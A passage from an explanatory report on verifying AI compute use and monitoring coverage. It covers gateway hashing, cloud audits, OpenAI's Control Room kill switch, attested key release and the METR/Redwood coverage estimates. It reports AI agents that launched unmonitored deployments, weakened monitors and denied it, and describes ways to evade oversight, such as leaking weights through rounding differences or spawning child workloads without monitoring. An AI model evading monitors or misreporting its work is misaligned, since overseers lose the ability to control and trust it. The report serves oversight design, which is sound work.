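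*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting a second processor next to each AI chip, with both inside a tamper-proof case. The second processor would monitor the data and instructions going to and from the chip. The processors in a cluster could combine their records into a single signed claim, such as that a model's training used fewer than a given number of operations, or that no model above a given size had ever been trained on those machines. The checker would learn almost nothing beyond whether the claim was true, so this approach would reveal the fewest trade secrets.

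Ansari says secure metering on the chip still needs research and development, and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop it and another four years for the chips to become widespread. Nvidia's H100 chips already contain counters that track operations, memory access and power use, but Nvidia designed these counters for finding software faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against someone determined to falsify the count.

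The security would have to be much better than on ordinary chips, because anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could sign false receipts. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in the hardware that Intel and AMD use to protect data and verify software. For a company that mainly wants to find forgotten workloads, the existing counters are probably good enough.

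### Fingerprints of everything that enters and leaves

The design Cankaya and colleagues published in June 2026 records the data that enters and leaves a data centre. All data cables between the cluster and the outside world pass through a gateway. The gateway overwrites the parts of each packet's header that a sender could use to carry a hidden message, and it releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing can't carry one either. It then computes hashes of the packets' contents and sends only the hashes to the checker. The operator has to store the contents.

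Later, the checker picks some of the hashes at random. The operator sends the matching contents to a secure facility, which confirms that they produce the same hashes and reruns the computation to check whether the declared model turns those inputs into those outputs. If 0.1% of the records are false, a random sample of 3,200 has a 96% chance of including at least one of them, however many records there are.

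Neither side has to trust a processor that the other supplied. A passive optical splitter, which divides the light in a fibre, gives the operator a copy of everything sent to the checker, so the operator can confirm that the checker receives only hashes. When the gateway needs random numbers, both sides contribute to them, so neither can choose the result.

The design depends on the gateway being the only way to communicate with the cluster, so someone has to inspect the building for radio transmitters, hidden cables and other channels. The paper doesn't cover that inspection, and it leaves exact repetition of the computation to other research. It focuses on models that answer outside customers through an API.

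The gateway makes it harder to get the results of undeclared work out of the building, but a hidden training run could still take place inside. Cankaya and colleagues therefore recommend combining the gateway with checks on how much computation the chips are doing. The gateway would also record no hashes from an internal model server if all the server's traffic stayed within the data centre. If an agent attacked an outside system, the gateway would record hashes of its traffic, but the hashes would not trigger an alert.

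An operator could also hide information in the model's ordinary answers. If the checker has to accept small rounding differences when it repeats a computation, the operator could use them to encode about 0.1 bits in each token. At that rate, 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens a second each could send out 40 megabits a second, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Software that gives exactly the same answer every time could close this channel. Cankaya and colleagues report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek has released such software, supposedly with little loss of speed.

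So far, the work is a design and a software simulation. The simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, about 2,500 times as much. Other researchers have built devices that rewrite packet headers at that speed, which makes the full design more plausible. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that the design still needs testing in practice, and they expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

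### Auditing what cloud providers supply

Cloud providers already have much of the information needed to account for the use of rented chips. Avellar and Grunewald propose regular audits of how much computation each provider supplies to each customer. These audits would be useful if the US government limited how much computing power foreign cloud providers may sell to certain customers. As of July 2026, US export controls didn't directly regulate access to cloud computing.

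The provider would collect its records of which clusters it assigned to a customer, along with bills and any measurements of utilisation or power. It would use the formula from the start of this section to calculate the customer's computation, add up all the customer's jobs and check the sum against the chip-hours it had billed. It would send the results to the government or an accredited auditor twice a year. To limit the burden, the audits could apply only to customers above a certain size in high-risk countries.

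A provider that can't measure utilisation may assume a standard figure, and its estimate can be far off as a result. If a customer rented 10,000 of the example's chips for 90 days, a provider assuming 40% utilisation would report $3.1 \times 10^{25}$ operations. If the true utilisation was between 30% and 50%, the correct figure would be between $2.3 \times 10^{25}$ and $3.9 \times 10^{25}$.

Someone checking monitoring coverage could avoid this problem by counting chip-hours. If the provider billed a developer for 21.6 million chip-hours and the developer's listed workloads add up to 19 million, the remaining 2.6 million need an explanation, whatever the utilisation was. The developer may have left some reserved chips idle for part of that time, which the provider's power measurements could help confirm.

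A customer could spread its work over several providers and stay below the limit at each, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers share information, as banks do to detect fraud. They rate the audits, a new method that providers could introduce within about a year, as moderately effective and relatively intrusive. The audits wouldn't require customers to hand over code, data or weights, but they would reveal how much computing power each customer buys, from which a competitor might guess the size of its next model.

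## How work ends up unregistered or unmonitored, and how to block it

Reconciliation and compute accounting find unlisted work after it has started. A developer can also set up its systems so that a model won't run unless the inventory lists the workload and a monitor is connected to it. This rule would have kept the unexplained server on machine m-133 in the earlier example from answering any requests. No single rule covers every case, because work goes unregistered or unmonitored for different reasons. For example, a rule that stops forgotten servers may not stop a copied model from running.

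### Seven kinds of gap

This table sorts gaps in coverage by what a checker fails to see. Each gap has a record that can reveal it and a rule that can prevent it.

| Gap | What the checker fails to see | Record that reveals it | Rule that closes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that nobody registered | The workload itself | Chip activity, compared with the scheduler's jobs | No chips and no model output without a registered job |
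| Local or custom setup | What the model reads, writes and does | Reads of the model's weights | The weights run only on approved server software |
| Model below the level at which monitoring is mandatory | What the model does, since the list shows it as exempt | A count of exempt workloads and the tools they can use | Requirements that depend on the task and the model's access, not only on its ability |
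| Workload started by another workload | What the child does, while its parent looks fully monitored | The parent's transcript, which contains the launch | The child inherits the parent's monitoring |
| Expired entry that is still running | That the server is still there | Requests that get answers after the expiry time | Credentials that expire with the entry |
| Copy of the weights outside managed storage | Every use of the copy | Large transfers out of managed storage | Encrypted weights, with keys only for approved servers |
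| Deliberate concealment by an insider | Whatever the insider can keep out of the records | Records that somebody else keeps | No single person can approve an exception or change the records |

Most of these gaps can arise without bad intent. A researcher may skip a twenty-minute registration form for a ten-minute test. A team may write its own server because the standard one can't run its experimental model, and lose the standard server's monitor as a result. The inventory may list the custom server correctly, which makes the missing monitor easy to overlook.

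Developers create a gap on purpose when they exempt weaker models from monitoring. OpenAI didn't previously require misalignment monitoring for models at about the level of its GPT-6 Luna, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI agents turned off their own guardrails*. OpenAI's rule for research evaluations still has a similar threshold, at the level of GPT‑5.6 Sol. Such exemptions save compute, and weaker models can usually do less harm. But a developer doesn't know a model's level until it has tested the model, and those tests are workloads that need monitoring too. Better tools or further training can also make a model more capable than it was when the developer classified it. And if a strong agent starts a server with a weak model and gives it work, the exempt model carries out part of the strong agent's plan.

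Temporary deployments often outlast their approval because nobody has the job of ending them. Researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on managing AI risks, studied a generic developer pieced together from public documents by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) reports that they found a named role that can put a model into temporary use before an audit is complete, but no role in the public record responsible for withdrawing it. Somebody inside each company may well do this, but an outside checker wouldn't know whom to ask.

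The analysis also describes a gap that no inventory would show. When a developer replaces the model behind its agents, the monitor keeps applying rules written for the old model until someone updates them, but the deployment still counts as monitored during that time.

Insiders are the hardest case because someone with enough access could affect both the workload and the records that would reveal it. A checker needs records the insider doesn't control, such as the cloud provider's bills or the electricity supplier's meter readings.

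### Watched agents with unwatched offspring

On October 20, 2026, OpenAI disclosed several cases in which an agent launched a new deployment with monitoring turned off, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*. OpenAI was still monitoring the agent, but nothing was monitoring the new deployment. The same disclosure covered two incidents, on October 3 and 6, in which agents doing routine coding work weakened monitoring or its alerts, and one of them then denied it.

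If the agent that started the six-hour server had done this, its monitor would have seen the command that launched the server and perhaps the evaluation scores that came back, but nothing the new model wrote or did in those six hours. A report that counted only the agents OpenAI knew about could still have shown 100% coverage.

The gap can also grow, because a deployment may start others. Suppose each launch has a 5% chance of dropping the monitor, and no later launch restores it. The share of deployments in generation $g$ that still have a monitor is then

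$$(1 - 0.05)^g$$

Coverage is 95% for an agent's direct children but only about 60% for the tenth generation. As far as anyone has reported, agents rarely start chains that long today. Still, if each deployment starts several others, most deployments will be in the latest generation, where coverage is lowest.

The parent's transcript should contain the launch of any such child, so a developer could search its stored transcripts for launches and check that every child had sent records to the monitoring system. Neither Help Net Security nor The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* gives a more exact number of unwatched deployments than "several" or describes what they did.

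One of two main readings of the agents' behaviour is that they follow instructions too literally, or are too determined to finish a task. If a user asks for an exact copy of a server that has no monitor, a literal-minded agent will leave the monitor out. OpenAI calls this "benign overpersistence", according to TechRadar. This reading fits the two incidents, because the agents were doing ordinary engineering and each had an instruction it could interpret broadly enough to apply to the monitor.

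The other possibility is that the models tend to avoid monitoring in particular. Both agents considered whether the monitor should stay on before they acted, so they didn't overlook it. The denial is also hard to explain as obedience, though models give wrong accounts of their work for other reasons too. OpenAI says, "we don't yet have a satisfying explanation for this behavior."

OpenAI plans to build paired evaluations, rerun agents many times from the same point to see how they continue, and examine the models' internal activity, according to Help Net Security. A paired evaluation gives a model two versions of a task that differ in one respect. For example, the component obstructing the agent might be a safety monitor in one version and a harmless usage counter in the other. If agents remove both equally often, the problem is probably overpersistence. If they remove the monitor more often,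 that suggests a tendency to avoid monitoring.

Such a test needs many runs because the behaviour seems to be rare. If agents removed the monitor in 4% of runs and the counter in 1.5%, a tester would need roughly 670 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

How much a developer can rely on instructions depends on why agents bypass monitoring. If they misunderstand what monitoring is for, clearer instructions should fix much of the problem. If they tend to avoid being monitored, an agent blocked by one check may look for another way, and the developer has to put the control where agents can't change it.

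As part of its first fix, OpenAI gave Auto-Review, the AI reviewer it requires for all internal use of Codex, specific instructions to detect and block attempts to disable misalignment monitoring. OpenAI had already expected Auto-Review to block attempts to get around security measures. The update should help, but it relies on one model to monitor another, and the reviewer can miss things.

Human code review has a similar weakness. According to the Oxford and SaferAI researchers, an agent submits code with its own account of what it did and why, and reviewers tend to accept the stated intent. Code and tests written by agents also build up over months, and reviewers come to use them as the standard for judging new work, so a missing monitor may look normal.

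Monitoring is safer when it is enforced from a part of the system that the agent has no permission to edit. In evaluation setups, OpenAI's monitors run inside the same service that handles the model's requests, which leaves the monitors within the agent's reach, according to Entrelíneas' *Dos agentes de inteligencia artificial de OpenAI*.

### A gate that rejects unregistered jobs

The scheduler is the simplest place for such a control. Before it assigns chips, it can check that the job has an inventory entry with an owner, a model version, a parent and an expiry time, and that the monitoring system is ready to receive the job's records. If either check fails, the scheduler rejects the job. Kubernetes already has a step for this, called admission control, where software can reject a request before any machine acts on it.

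A scheduler can't reject work that nobody submits to it, such as a server that an agent starts on its own job's chips. A second gate can catch this case if it checks every request to a model, no matter which job's chips the model runs on.

OpenAI announced a gate of this kind, called Control Room, on November 9, 2026. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how it works. When a researcher starts a job, the job's code requests a unique ID from Control Room. Each time the job requests model output, it sends the ID to the inference engine, the software that runs the model. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue, and rejects the request if a monitor or a person has ordered the job to stop.

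OpenAI put the check in the engine because researchers write their own job code, change it often and organise it in many different ways. The inference software has far fewer versions, and OpenAI manages them centrally. Once Control Room has stopped a job, the job can't get any output even if its code is faulty, as Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* explains. One engine can serve several jobs and one job can use several engines, so OpenAI can use the ID to stop one job everywhere without affecting the others.

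A stop order takes effect within 35 seconds of reaching Control Room. The delay comes from a cache, a short-term store of recent approvals that lets the engines avoid checking every request afresh. An agent that writes 100 tokens a second could produce up to 3,500 more tokens in that time. OpenAI is working to reduce the delay to zero, but the time people take to decide is likely to matter far more. When a model in training reached the internet in September, a person was soon reviewing the alert, but the run didn't stop automatically as it should have. Staff were confused about whether to stop it, and they ended it by hand two and a half hours later. An agent writing at the same speed could have produced 900,000 tokens in that time. Diario TI notes that OpenAI hasn't said how long a stop order usually takes to reach Control Room.

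Stopping a job's model output also doesn't stop everything the job is doing. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* says the underlying process may keep running. A program that an agent had already written and started might therefore continue. A training run that learns only from stored text doesn't need model output, so checking output requests gives little control over it. The scheduler or the chip-hour account would have to cover such runs.

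The gate works only on engines connected to it. OpenAI therefore runs continuous sweeps for engines launched without Control Room or with the connection turned off, whether by accident or on purpose. Some sweeps use ordinary software and others use AI agents. They are a form of network discovery, so they depend on OpenAI knowing where to look. A published count of the engines found by these sweeps would be useful evidence of how well the gate works. CIOL reports that OpenAI has published neither independent test results nor the number of jobs Control Room has stopped.

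A job ID shows that a job is registered, but the job's monitor could have crashed an hour ago. A developer could make the engine's approval depend on a recent heartbeat from the monitor, so that the model stops running if the monitor fails.

### Monitoring that passes from parent to child

The October cases call for a rule that a child workload has at least as much monitoring as its parent. If a developer ranks its monitoring from 0 (none) to 3 (live review of everything), the rule is

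$$m_{\text{child}} \ge \max(m_{\text{parent}},\ m_{\text{required}})$$

where $m_{\text{required}}$ is the level that the child's own model and task call for. Suppose an agent at level 3 starts a server with a small model that would normally need no monitoring. The server also gets level 3. This closes part of the gap that capability thresholds leave, because a strong agent can't hand its work to an exempt model without the monitoring following.

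Linux, the operating system on most AI servers, has long had a mechanism like this. A program can set a seccomp filter, which limits the requests it can make to the operating system. Every program it then starts inherits the filter, and none of them can remove it, though they can add stricter ones. The operating system enforces the filter, so it doesn't depend on the programs' cooperation.

Monitoring is harder to inherit across a large cluster than on one machine, because an agent may ask a separate service to start a server, and the new server's record may name the service as its parent. For the server to inherit the right monitoring, the request must include the agent's ID. Linking the server to the agent would also help in an emergency, since staff who stop an agent usually want to stop everything it has started. Neither Raj nor Diario TI mentions whether Control Room links a job to its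 parent.

The rule can also add a lot of compute for little safety, such as when an agent uses a small model to sort a billion documents and all that text must be reviewed live. A developer could allow less monitoring for children that have no tools and no network access, but the engine should then enforce those limits itself rather than rely on the agent's description of the job.

### Credentials that run out

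Many API keys and other credentials work until someone cancels them, so a forgotten server can keep its access for years. A short-lived credential expires after a set time, such as an hour, and the workload then has to request a new one. The issuing service can check at each request that the workload still has a valid inventory entry.

The six-hour server's entry expired at 10:10. If its last hourly credential started at 10:05, the server could keep its access until 11:05. To prevent this, the issuing service should never let a credential outlast the entry. Short credential lifetimes also limit the damage from stolen keys, like the one attackers took from METR in March.

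Shorter credential lifetimes increase traffic to the issuing service. With 100,000 workloads, one-hour credentials need about 28 renewals a second, while 35-second credentials need almost 2,900. Work also stops sooner if the issuing service fails.

An expired credential blocks work only where something checks it. A server that has already loaded a model into memory no longer needs access to the weight storage, so it could keep answering anyone who can reach it. The engine therefore also has to check its own authorisation, but a modified engine may not.

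### Weights that only approved servers can read

A developer can make modified software useless by withholding the key to the model. In attested key release, a server gets the key that decrypts the weights only after its hardware has reported which software it is running. The process has five steps:

1. The developer stores the weights only in encrypted form. A separate key service holds the key.
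2. When a server starts, its hardware computes a hash of the software it has loaded.
3. The key service sends the server a new random number. The hardware signs this number together with the hash, so that nobody can reuse an old report.
4. The key service checks the signature, looks for the hash on a list of approved software, and confirms that the workload has a current inventory entry.
5. If all of this is in order, the key service encrypts the key so that only this server can read it, and sends it.

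If a person or an agent removes the monitor from the server software, for any reason, the software's hash changes and the server doesn't get the key to decrypt the weights. Copies of the encrypted weights on other disks are also unusable without the key, a protection that storage logs can't provide.

The protection covers only what goes into the hash. If the software has a monitoring setting that it loads after starting, its hash is the same whether the setting is on or off. An agent could then launch an approved server with monitoring off and still get the key. To prevent this, the developer has to either build the monitor into the approved software, with no switch to turn it off, or include the settings in the hash.

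Attestation suits software that rarely changes. If 200 researchers each changed their code five times a day, someone would have to approve 1,000 new hashes a day, and approval would soon become a formality. This is another reason to put the controls in the inference engine rather than in the research code. Attestation is harder for training, because researchers often change the software that handles the weights. Once a server has decrypted the weights, they are readable in its memory, so the approved software must not let anyone copy them out.

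Control Room, as Diario TI describes it, relies on job IDs and sweeps. Neither Diario TI nor Raj mentions attested key release.

### Public lists of approved software

With attested key release, whoever keeps the list of approved software could add a version without a monitor, and every check would still succeed. A transparency log makes such an addition visible. It is a public list that its operator can add to, but nobody can remove or change an entry without detection.

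The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, which protects websites. A certificate is a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular website, and browsers use it to recognise the real site. Hundreds of organisations can issue certificates, and for a long time a false one could go unnoticed. In 2011, attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch issuer, and created false certificates for Google and many other sites.

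Today, issuers submit certificates to public logs, and each log returns a signed promise to include the certificate. Chrome and Safari reject certificates without these promises. Website owners can then search the logs for certificates they never requested. In 2015, for example, Google found in the logs a certificate for google.com that it hadn't requested. The security company Symantec had issued it during a test.

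The logs store their entries in a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until a single hash represents the whole list. To prove that an entry is in a list of $n$ entries, the log has to supply only about $\log_2 n$ hashes. For a billion certificates that is 30 hashes, or about one kilobyte. A similar proof shows that today's list still contains everything in yesterday's. A dishonest log operator could still show different lists to different people, so observers have to compare the versions they receive.

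Apple applied the idea to AI servers in 2024 with Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests that are too demanding for a user's Apple device. Apple publishes the software for these servers and records the hash of every version in a transparency log. The user's device encrypts each request so that only servers running a logged version can read it.

An AI developer could encrypt its weights and release the keys only to logged software. An auditor could then inspect each logged version to confirm that it contains a working monitor. A developer that didn't want to publish its software could publish only the hashes and show the software itself only to auditors.

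In Apple's system, the user's device does the checking, whereas a developer's key service would belong to the company whose compliance is in question. An outside party would therefore need to hold part of the key, or the key service would have to attest to its own software as well. Apple also built Private Cloud Compute to keep users' requests private, even from its own staff, and deliberately left out general-purpose logging. The design shows that outsiders can verify which software a large service runs, but a monitoring system would have to use that verification to confirm that logging takes place.

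A log also doesn't block a bad version of the software. Somebody has to read the entries to catch it, and far fewer people would read a log of a developer's internal software than read the logs of website certificates.

### Is OpenAI's safety-case rule in force?

In its October disclosure, OpenAI said it planned to require a monitoring safety case for every category of workload, showing that the monitoring for that category is good enough. TechRadar reports that OpenAI would automatically terminate workloads that have no safety case or don't meet its terms.

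Part of this seems to be in force. In September, OpenAI described safety cases for training as something it was working towards. By November 9, according to Raj, it said that every research workload in which a model acts as an agent (agentic inference) must be linked to an approved safety case. On November 18, OpenAI listed safety cases among the processes it had already introduced.

None of these statements confirms that OpenAI automatically terminates a workload for lacking a safety case. Control Room could do this, because every job has to request an ID before it can use a model. But in the terminations that Raj and Diario TI describe, a monitor or a person first decides that something has gone wrong. It is unclear whether an approved safety case always includes a case for the monitoring. The November requirement covers agentic research, while the October plan covered every category of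 workload. Control Room doesn't cover the systems that serve OpenAI's customers.

An auditor could test in an afternoon whether OpenAI enforces the rule that agentic jobs need a safety case by submitting a harmless job without one. If the job runs, the rule isn't being enforced. The auditor could then start a job with a valid safety case, ask OpenAI to withdraw the case, and measure how long the job keeps running.

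Using one safety case per category keeps the paperwork manageable, but each job has to be labeled with the right category. A hacking evaluation with reduced safeguards could run under the safety case for ordinary coding tests if someone mislabeled it. The engine could catch some of these errors by comparing the label with what the job requests, such as a model version without its usual safeguards.

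### Exceptions, delays and trust

Every gate needs a plan for what happens when it fails. Control Room is fail-closed, meaning the engines reject all requests while it is down. In early November this rule already applied to all research with frontier models, and The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reported that OpenAI would extend it to other research within days. If the engines instead kept working while the gate was down, activity would go unchecked during every outage.

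However, a gate that fails closed would halt research for about 43 minutes a month even if it worked 99.9% of the time. On the example cluster of 100,000 chips, that is 72,000 lost chip-hours. After a few such outages, staff will want a way to override the gate, and sometimes they will have a good reason. For example, security staff may urgently need to run their own agents during an attack.

An override is much less dangerous if two people have to approve it, it is automatically added to the inventory, and it expires automatically. Expiry matters most, because a developer that grants five exceptions a week will have 260 open after a year if none expires, but about ten open at any time if each lasts two weeks. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers warn that permission exceptions can pile up and staff can trim monitoring rules that have never flagged anything real, even though each decision seems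 sensible at the time. A checker can ask for the number of open exceptions and the age of the oldest.

Delay is a more everyday problem. OpenAI says its new requirements slow its model releases. If approval for a six-hour evaluation takes two days, researchers have a strong incentive to reserve chips under one approved job and run everything inside it, which hides the separate jobs from the scheduler. Approving categories of work in advance and issuing each job's ID automatically, as OpenAI appears to do, removes much of that incentive.

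All of these controls depend on the people who administer the gate, approve the software, and manage the key service. Requiring two of them to agree on any change protects against one dishonest administrator, but it doesn't help if the company's leaders want an exception. Attestation shifts some of the trust to chip makers, whose security hardware has a long record of vulnerabilities.

Outsiders may soon be able to test some of this. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators, which will get access to source code and monitoring systems where their work requires it (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). METR will assess monitoring but focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, while the deployments that agents launch on their own are likely to be small and run elsewhere. Apollo Research, another of the four, addresses the problem more directly.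 *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) puts first, among the claims that Apollo's evaluators should test, the claim that monitors are in place across all internal deployment contexts. It leaves out sandboxes and blocking, so the gates would need a separate test.

OpenAI already has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet and escape their security boundaries, to find weaknesses before other agents do. It could also have them try, under supervision, to start a deployment without a monitor. The share of attempts that succeeded would be much better evidence of how easily monitoring can be avoided than a lack of known cases.

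No gate works on computers that the developer doesn't control. The chatbot that the model reached in September ran on another company's servers, where OpenAI's engines and job IDs had no effect. OpenAI has since cut its research clusters off from the internet, which blocks that route if the isolation holds. It can't do the same for every agent that helps employees with practical work, because many need the internet to be useful. The gate also doesn't cover outside testers or cloud accounts that the security team doesn't know about, unless the developer hands over the model only on condition that it runs on approved software.

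## How much of their activity developers say they monitor

In March 2026, OpenAI said that less than 0.1% of the traffic from its internal coding agents was outside its monitoring. In October, METR and Redwood Research estimated that, as recently as July, between 6% and 25% of OpenAI's internal agent traffic from its newer models had not been eligible for monitoring. OpenAI's later claims are broader, but they use words such as "every" and "most" instead of percentages.

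| Date | Claim | Unit | Scope | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Less than 0.1% unmonitored | Traffic | Internal coding agents | OpenAI |
| July 21 (published October 22) | 75% to 94% eligible for monitoring | Traffic | Internal agents running on models at least as capable as GPT-5.5 | METR and Redwood |
| August | All must have monitoring | Training runs and evaluations | Reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above | Nobody: this is OpenAI's rule, not a measurement |
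| October 29 | All monitored | Training runs, evaluations and Codex traffic | Reinforcement learning and evaluations of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra; all internal use of Codex | OpenAI |
| October 29 | "Most" monitored | Workloads | Models more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking | OpenAI |
| November 18 | All monitored | Deployments | Internal deployments of frontier models that use tools | OpenAI |

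Only the July estimate comes from outside the company. It can't confirm the October and November claims, because METR and Redwood examined an earlier version of the monitoring system.

### Do the two percentages conflict?

The March figure covered a narrow class of activity. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reported that OpenAI used the monitor across its "standard internal deployments" and reviewed each session after it ended. The unmonitored traffic came mostly from bespoke or local setups, and OpenAI said it was working to cover the rest. It didn't define "traffic", which could mean sessions, requests or tokens. If it meant sessions, up to 10,000 in every ten million could have gone unmonitored.

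METR and Redwood's estimate covered internal agents of every kind. Suppose coding agents produced a share $c$ of that traffic, OpenAI monitored 99.9% of it, and it monitored a share $x$ of everything else. Then

$$\text{coverage} = 0.999c + x(1 - c)$$

If OpenAI monitored no other agents ($x$ = 0), total coverage would be about 75% when coding agents produced 75% of the traffic, and about 94% when they produced 94%. Both published figures could therefore be correct. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report on the Hugging Face attack that monitoring had concentrated on internal coding, which makes this more plausible. Nobody has published coding agents' share of the traffic, but the figures would contradict each other only if that share were more than about 94% and the March level of coverage still held in July.

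The coverage reported in March may well not have held over the four months between the two figures, as the models had changed. In March, OpenAI counted GPT-5.4 Thinking among its most powerful models and used it as the monitor. The later estimate covers only models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5, so much of that traffic probably came from models that the March figure didn't include. Coverage can fall even if nobody switches off a monitor, for example if staff start using a new model through a new tool before engineers have connected the tool to the monitor.

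Another difference is that CNA's account gives the share of traffic that is "eligible", meaning the monitoring system is supposed to examine it. That share is a ceiling on how much the system does examine. In the earlier example of a million agent actions, software examined 92% of the eligible ones. At that rate, if 75% to 94% of traffic were eligible, software would examine about 69% to 86% of all traffic. The March figure may also overstate the share examined, because traffic that a monitor is supposed to cover can still fail to reach it.

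The two percentages may be consistent, but public information isn't enough to tell. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing its total agent traffic for one week, split between coding and other agents, with the eligible and examined shares of each. Until then, METR and Redwood's range is the better guide to OpenAI's coverage before it expanded its monitoring in the summer, because it counts a wider class of activity and comes from people who don't work for the company.

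### "Every", "all" and "most"

OpenAI used the two-week pause in reinforcement learning that it announced in August to expand "the coverage of our monitoring systems". The monitoring previously covered high-risk internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI then also required monitoring for evaluations with tools of models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above. After deciding on August 7 that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, it extended the requirement to everything Astra does with tools.

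The October statement uses a higher threshold. The Tribune reports that OpenAI claimed complete coverage of reinforcement learning and evaluations only for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, a stronger model than Sol. Diario TI adds that the claim also covers every environment in which these models run with tools. For other models above GPT-5.5 Thinking, OpenAI claimed to monitor "most workloads".

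OpenAI may still have been following its August rule for Sol, because "most" could reflect workloads that the rule never covered, such as those without tools. But OpenAI did not claim in October that it was fully meeting the rule.

"Most" is also a weak claim. METR and Redwood's estimate of 75% to 94%, for nearly the same group of models, was already most of the traffic. OpenAI could have made a similar claim about its internal agents in July, before the expansion. Its coverage has very probably risen since then, but the wording doesn't show by how much.

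A workload can also count as monitored if OpenAI's AI reviewer has read very little of it. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised* reports that classifiers select most of what the reviewer reads outside frontier reinforcement learning and internal Codex use.

The November statement is the broadest. OpenAI wrote that it now monitors its frontier models in most settings, inside and outside the company, and in "all internal deployments that use tools". OpenAI's use of "internal deployments" excludes research, which the October statement covers separately. More seriously, OpenAI had disclosed less than a month earlier that some of its agents had launched deployments with monitoring turned off. Unless OpenAI can reliably find the deployments its agents start, its claim covers only the deployments it knows about.

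OpenAI could use Control Room, the gate it announced in November, to quantify some of these statements. Control Room is already in place across OpenAI's research infrastructure, according to Raj, and it issues an ID to each research job that uses a model. OpenAI could publish the percentage of issued IDs that have a working monitor, along with the number of unconnected engines its sweeps have found. The second figure would give outsiders at least some evidence about what the percentage leaves out.

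Large numbers in safety documents can be mistaken for coverage figures. In September, OpenAI reported a simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol did. This is evidence of how the two models behave, as judged by the monitor, but not of what share of real Codex tasks a monitor read. In the same document, OpenAI says it is deploying misalignment monitoring "broadly", which no outsider could check.

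### How METR and Redwood examined OpenAI

METR and Redwood examined OpenAI's internal monitoring to estimate how much of the company's agent activity it covered and to find out whether agents could disable or get around it. Each assigned one researcher from July 21 to August 11, for a total of 32 working days.

The assessors worked on site with access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. The Straits Times reports that they assessed the system as it existed on or before July 21, while OpenAI was already expanding it. OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face that same day, so the estimate of 75% to 94% roughly describes the monitoring it had when the attack happened. It isn't clear whether the "internal agent traffic" in the estimate includes the cybersecurity evaluations behind the attack.

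Reading the code is a good way to find out which traffic is eligible, because the code contains the rules that decide which conversations go to the monitor. That may be why the evaluators reported eligibility, though this is a guess. They would have needed the monitor's output to find out how much traffic it examined, and something like cloud bills or measurements of chip activity to test whether the traffic total was complete. Published accounts mention code, documents and conversations with staff, but don't make clear whether the evaluators also saw any of these records.

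The review also found weaknesses in the monitoring system. OpenAI has reported repairs, which METR and Redwood haven't verified.

The full 61-page report is unpublished, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had removed from the public summary. They said the pilot was never meant to make OpenAI's monitoring fully transparent to the public, according to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, which relays a CNBC report. Without the full report, outsiders can't reconstruct the estimate or work out why its range is so wide. Still, the evaluators published a figure well below the one OpenAI had given for its coding agents, which is some evidence that they weren't just repeating the company.

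### What METR learned at four developers

All the figures in the table concern OpenAI, so they don't show how developers compare, or whether Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI have published figures of their own. Anthropic has described some of its coverage in words. In August, for example, it acknowledged that its monitoring had missed some evaluations, particularly those run by outside firms. GovAI knew of no company besides OpenAI and Anthropic that had published anything about how well its monitoring of internal agents works.

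The closest thing to an industry-wide comparison is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published on May 19, 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their unedited chains of thought, along with non-public information about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose in the public report.

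METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Such a deployment would normally be missing from the developer's inventory. METR divided the question into means (which harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the safeguards). It concluded that agents in February and March plausibly had all three for small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust, that is, hard for the developer to detect and stop.

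Opportunity depends partly on monitoring, so METR's judgement about opportunity is also a judgement about how well monitoring worked in practice. It covers a period that ended on March 16, the same month OpenAI claimed to monitor more than 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. METR's conclusion applies to internal agents in general and doesn't single out OpenAI, but it suggests that very high coverage of one kind of agent gives limited reassurance about a company as a whole.

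The report's executive summary gives no coverage percentage for any of the four companies, and METR writes that it tried not to invite "salient comparisons" between them. METR also states that, except where the report notes otherwise, companies removed nothing that was important to its conclusions. This statement is useful, but it depends on METR's view of what was important, which METR calls a subjective judgement. Suppose a company told METR that it monitored 80% of its agents and then withheld the number from publication. METR could still say that nothing important was removed if it thought the number made little difference to its conclusions about risk.

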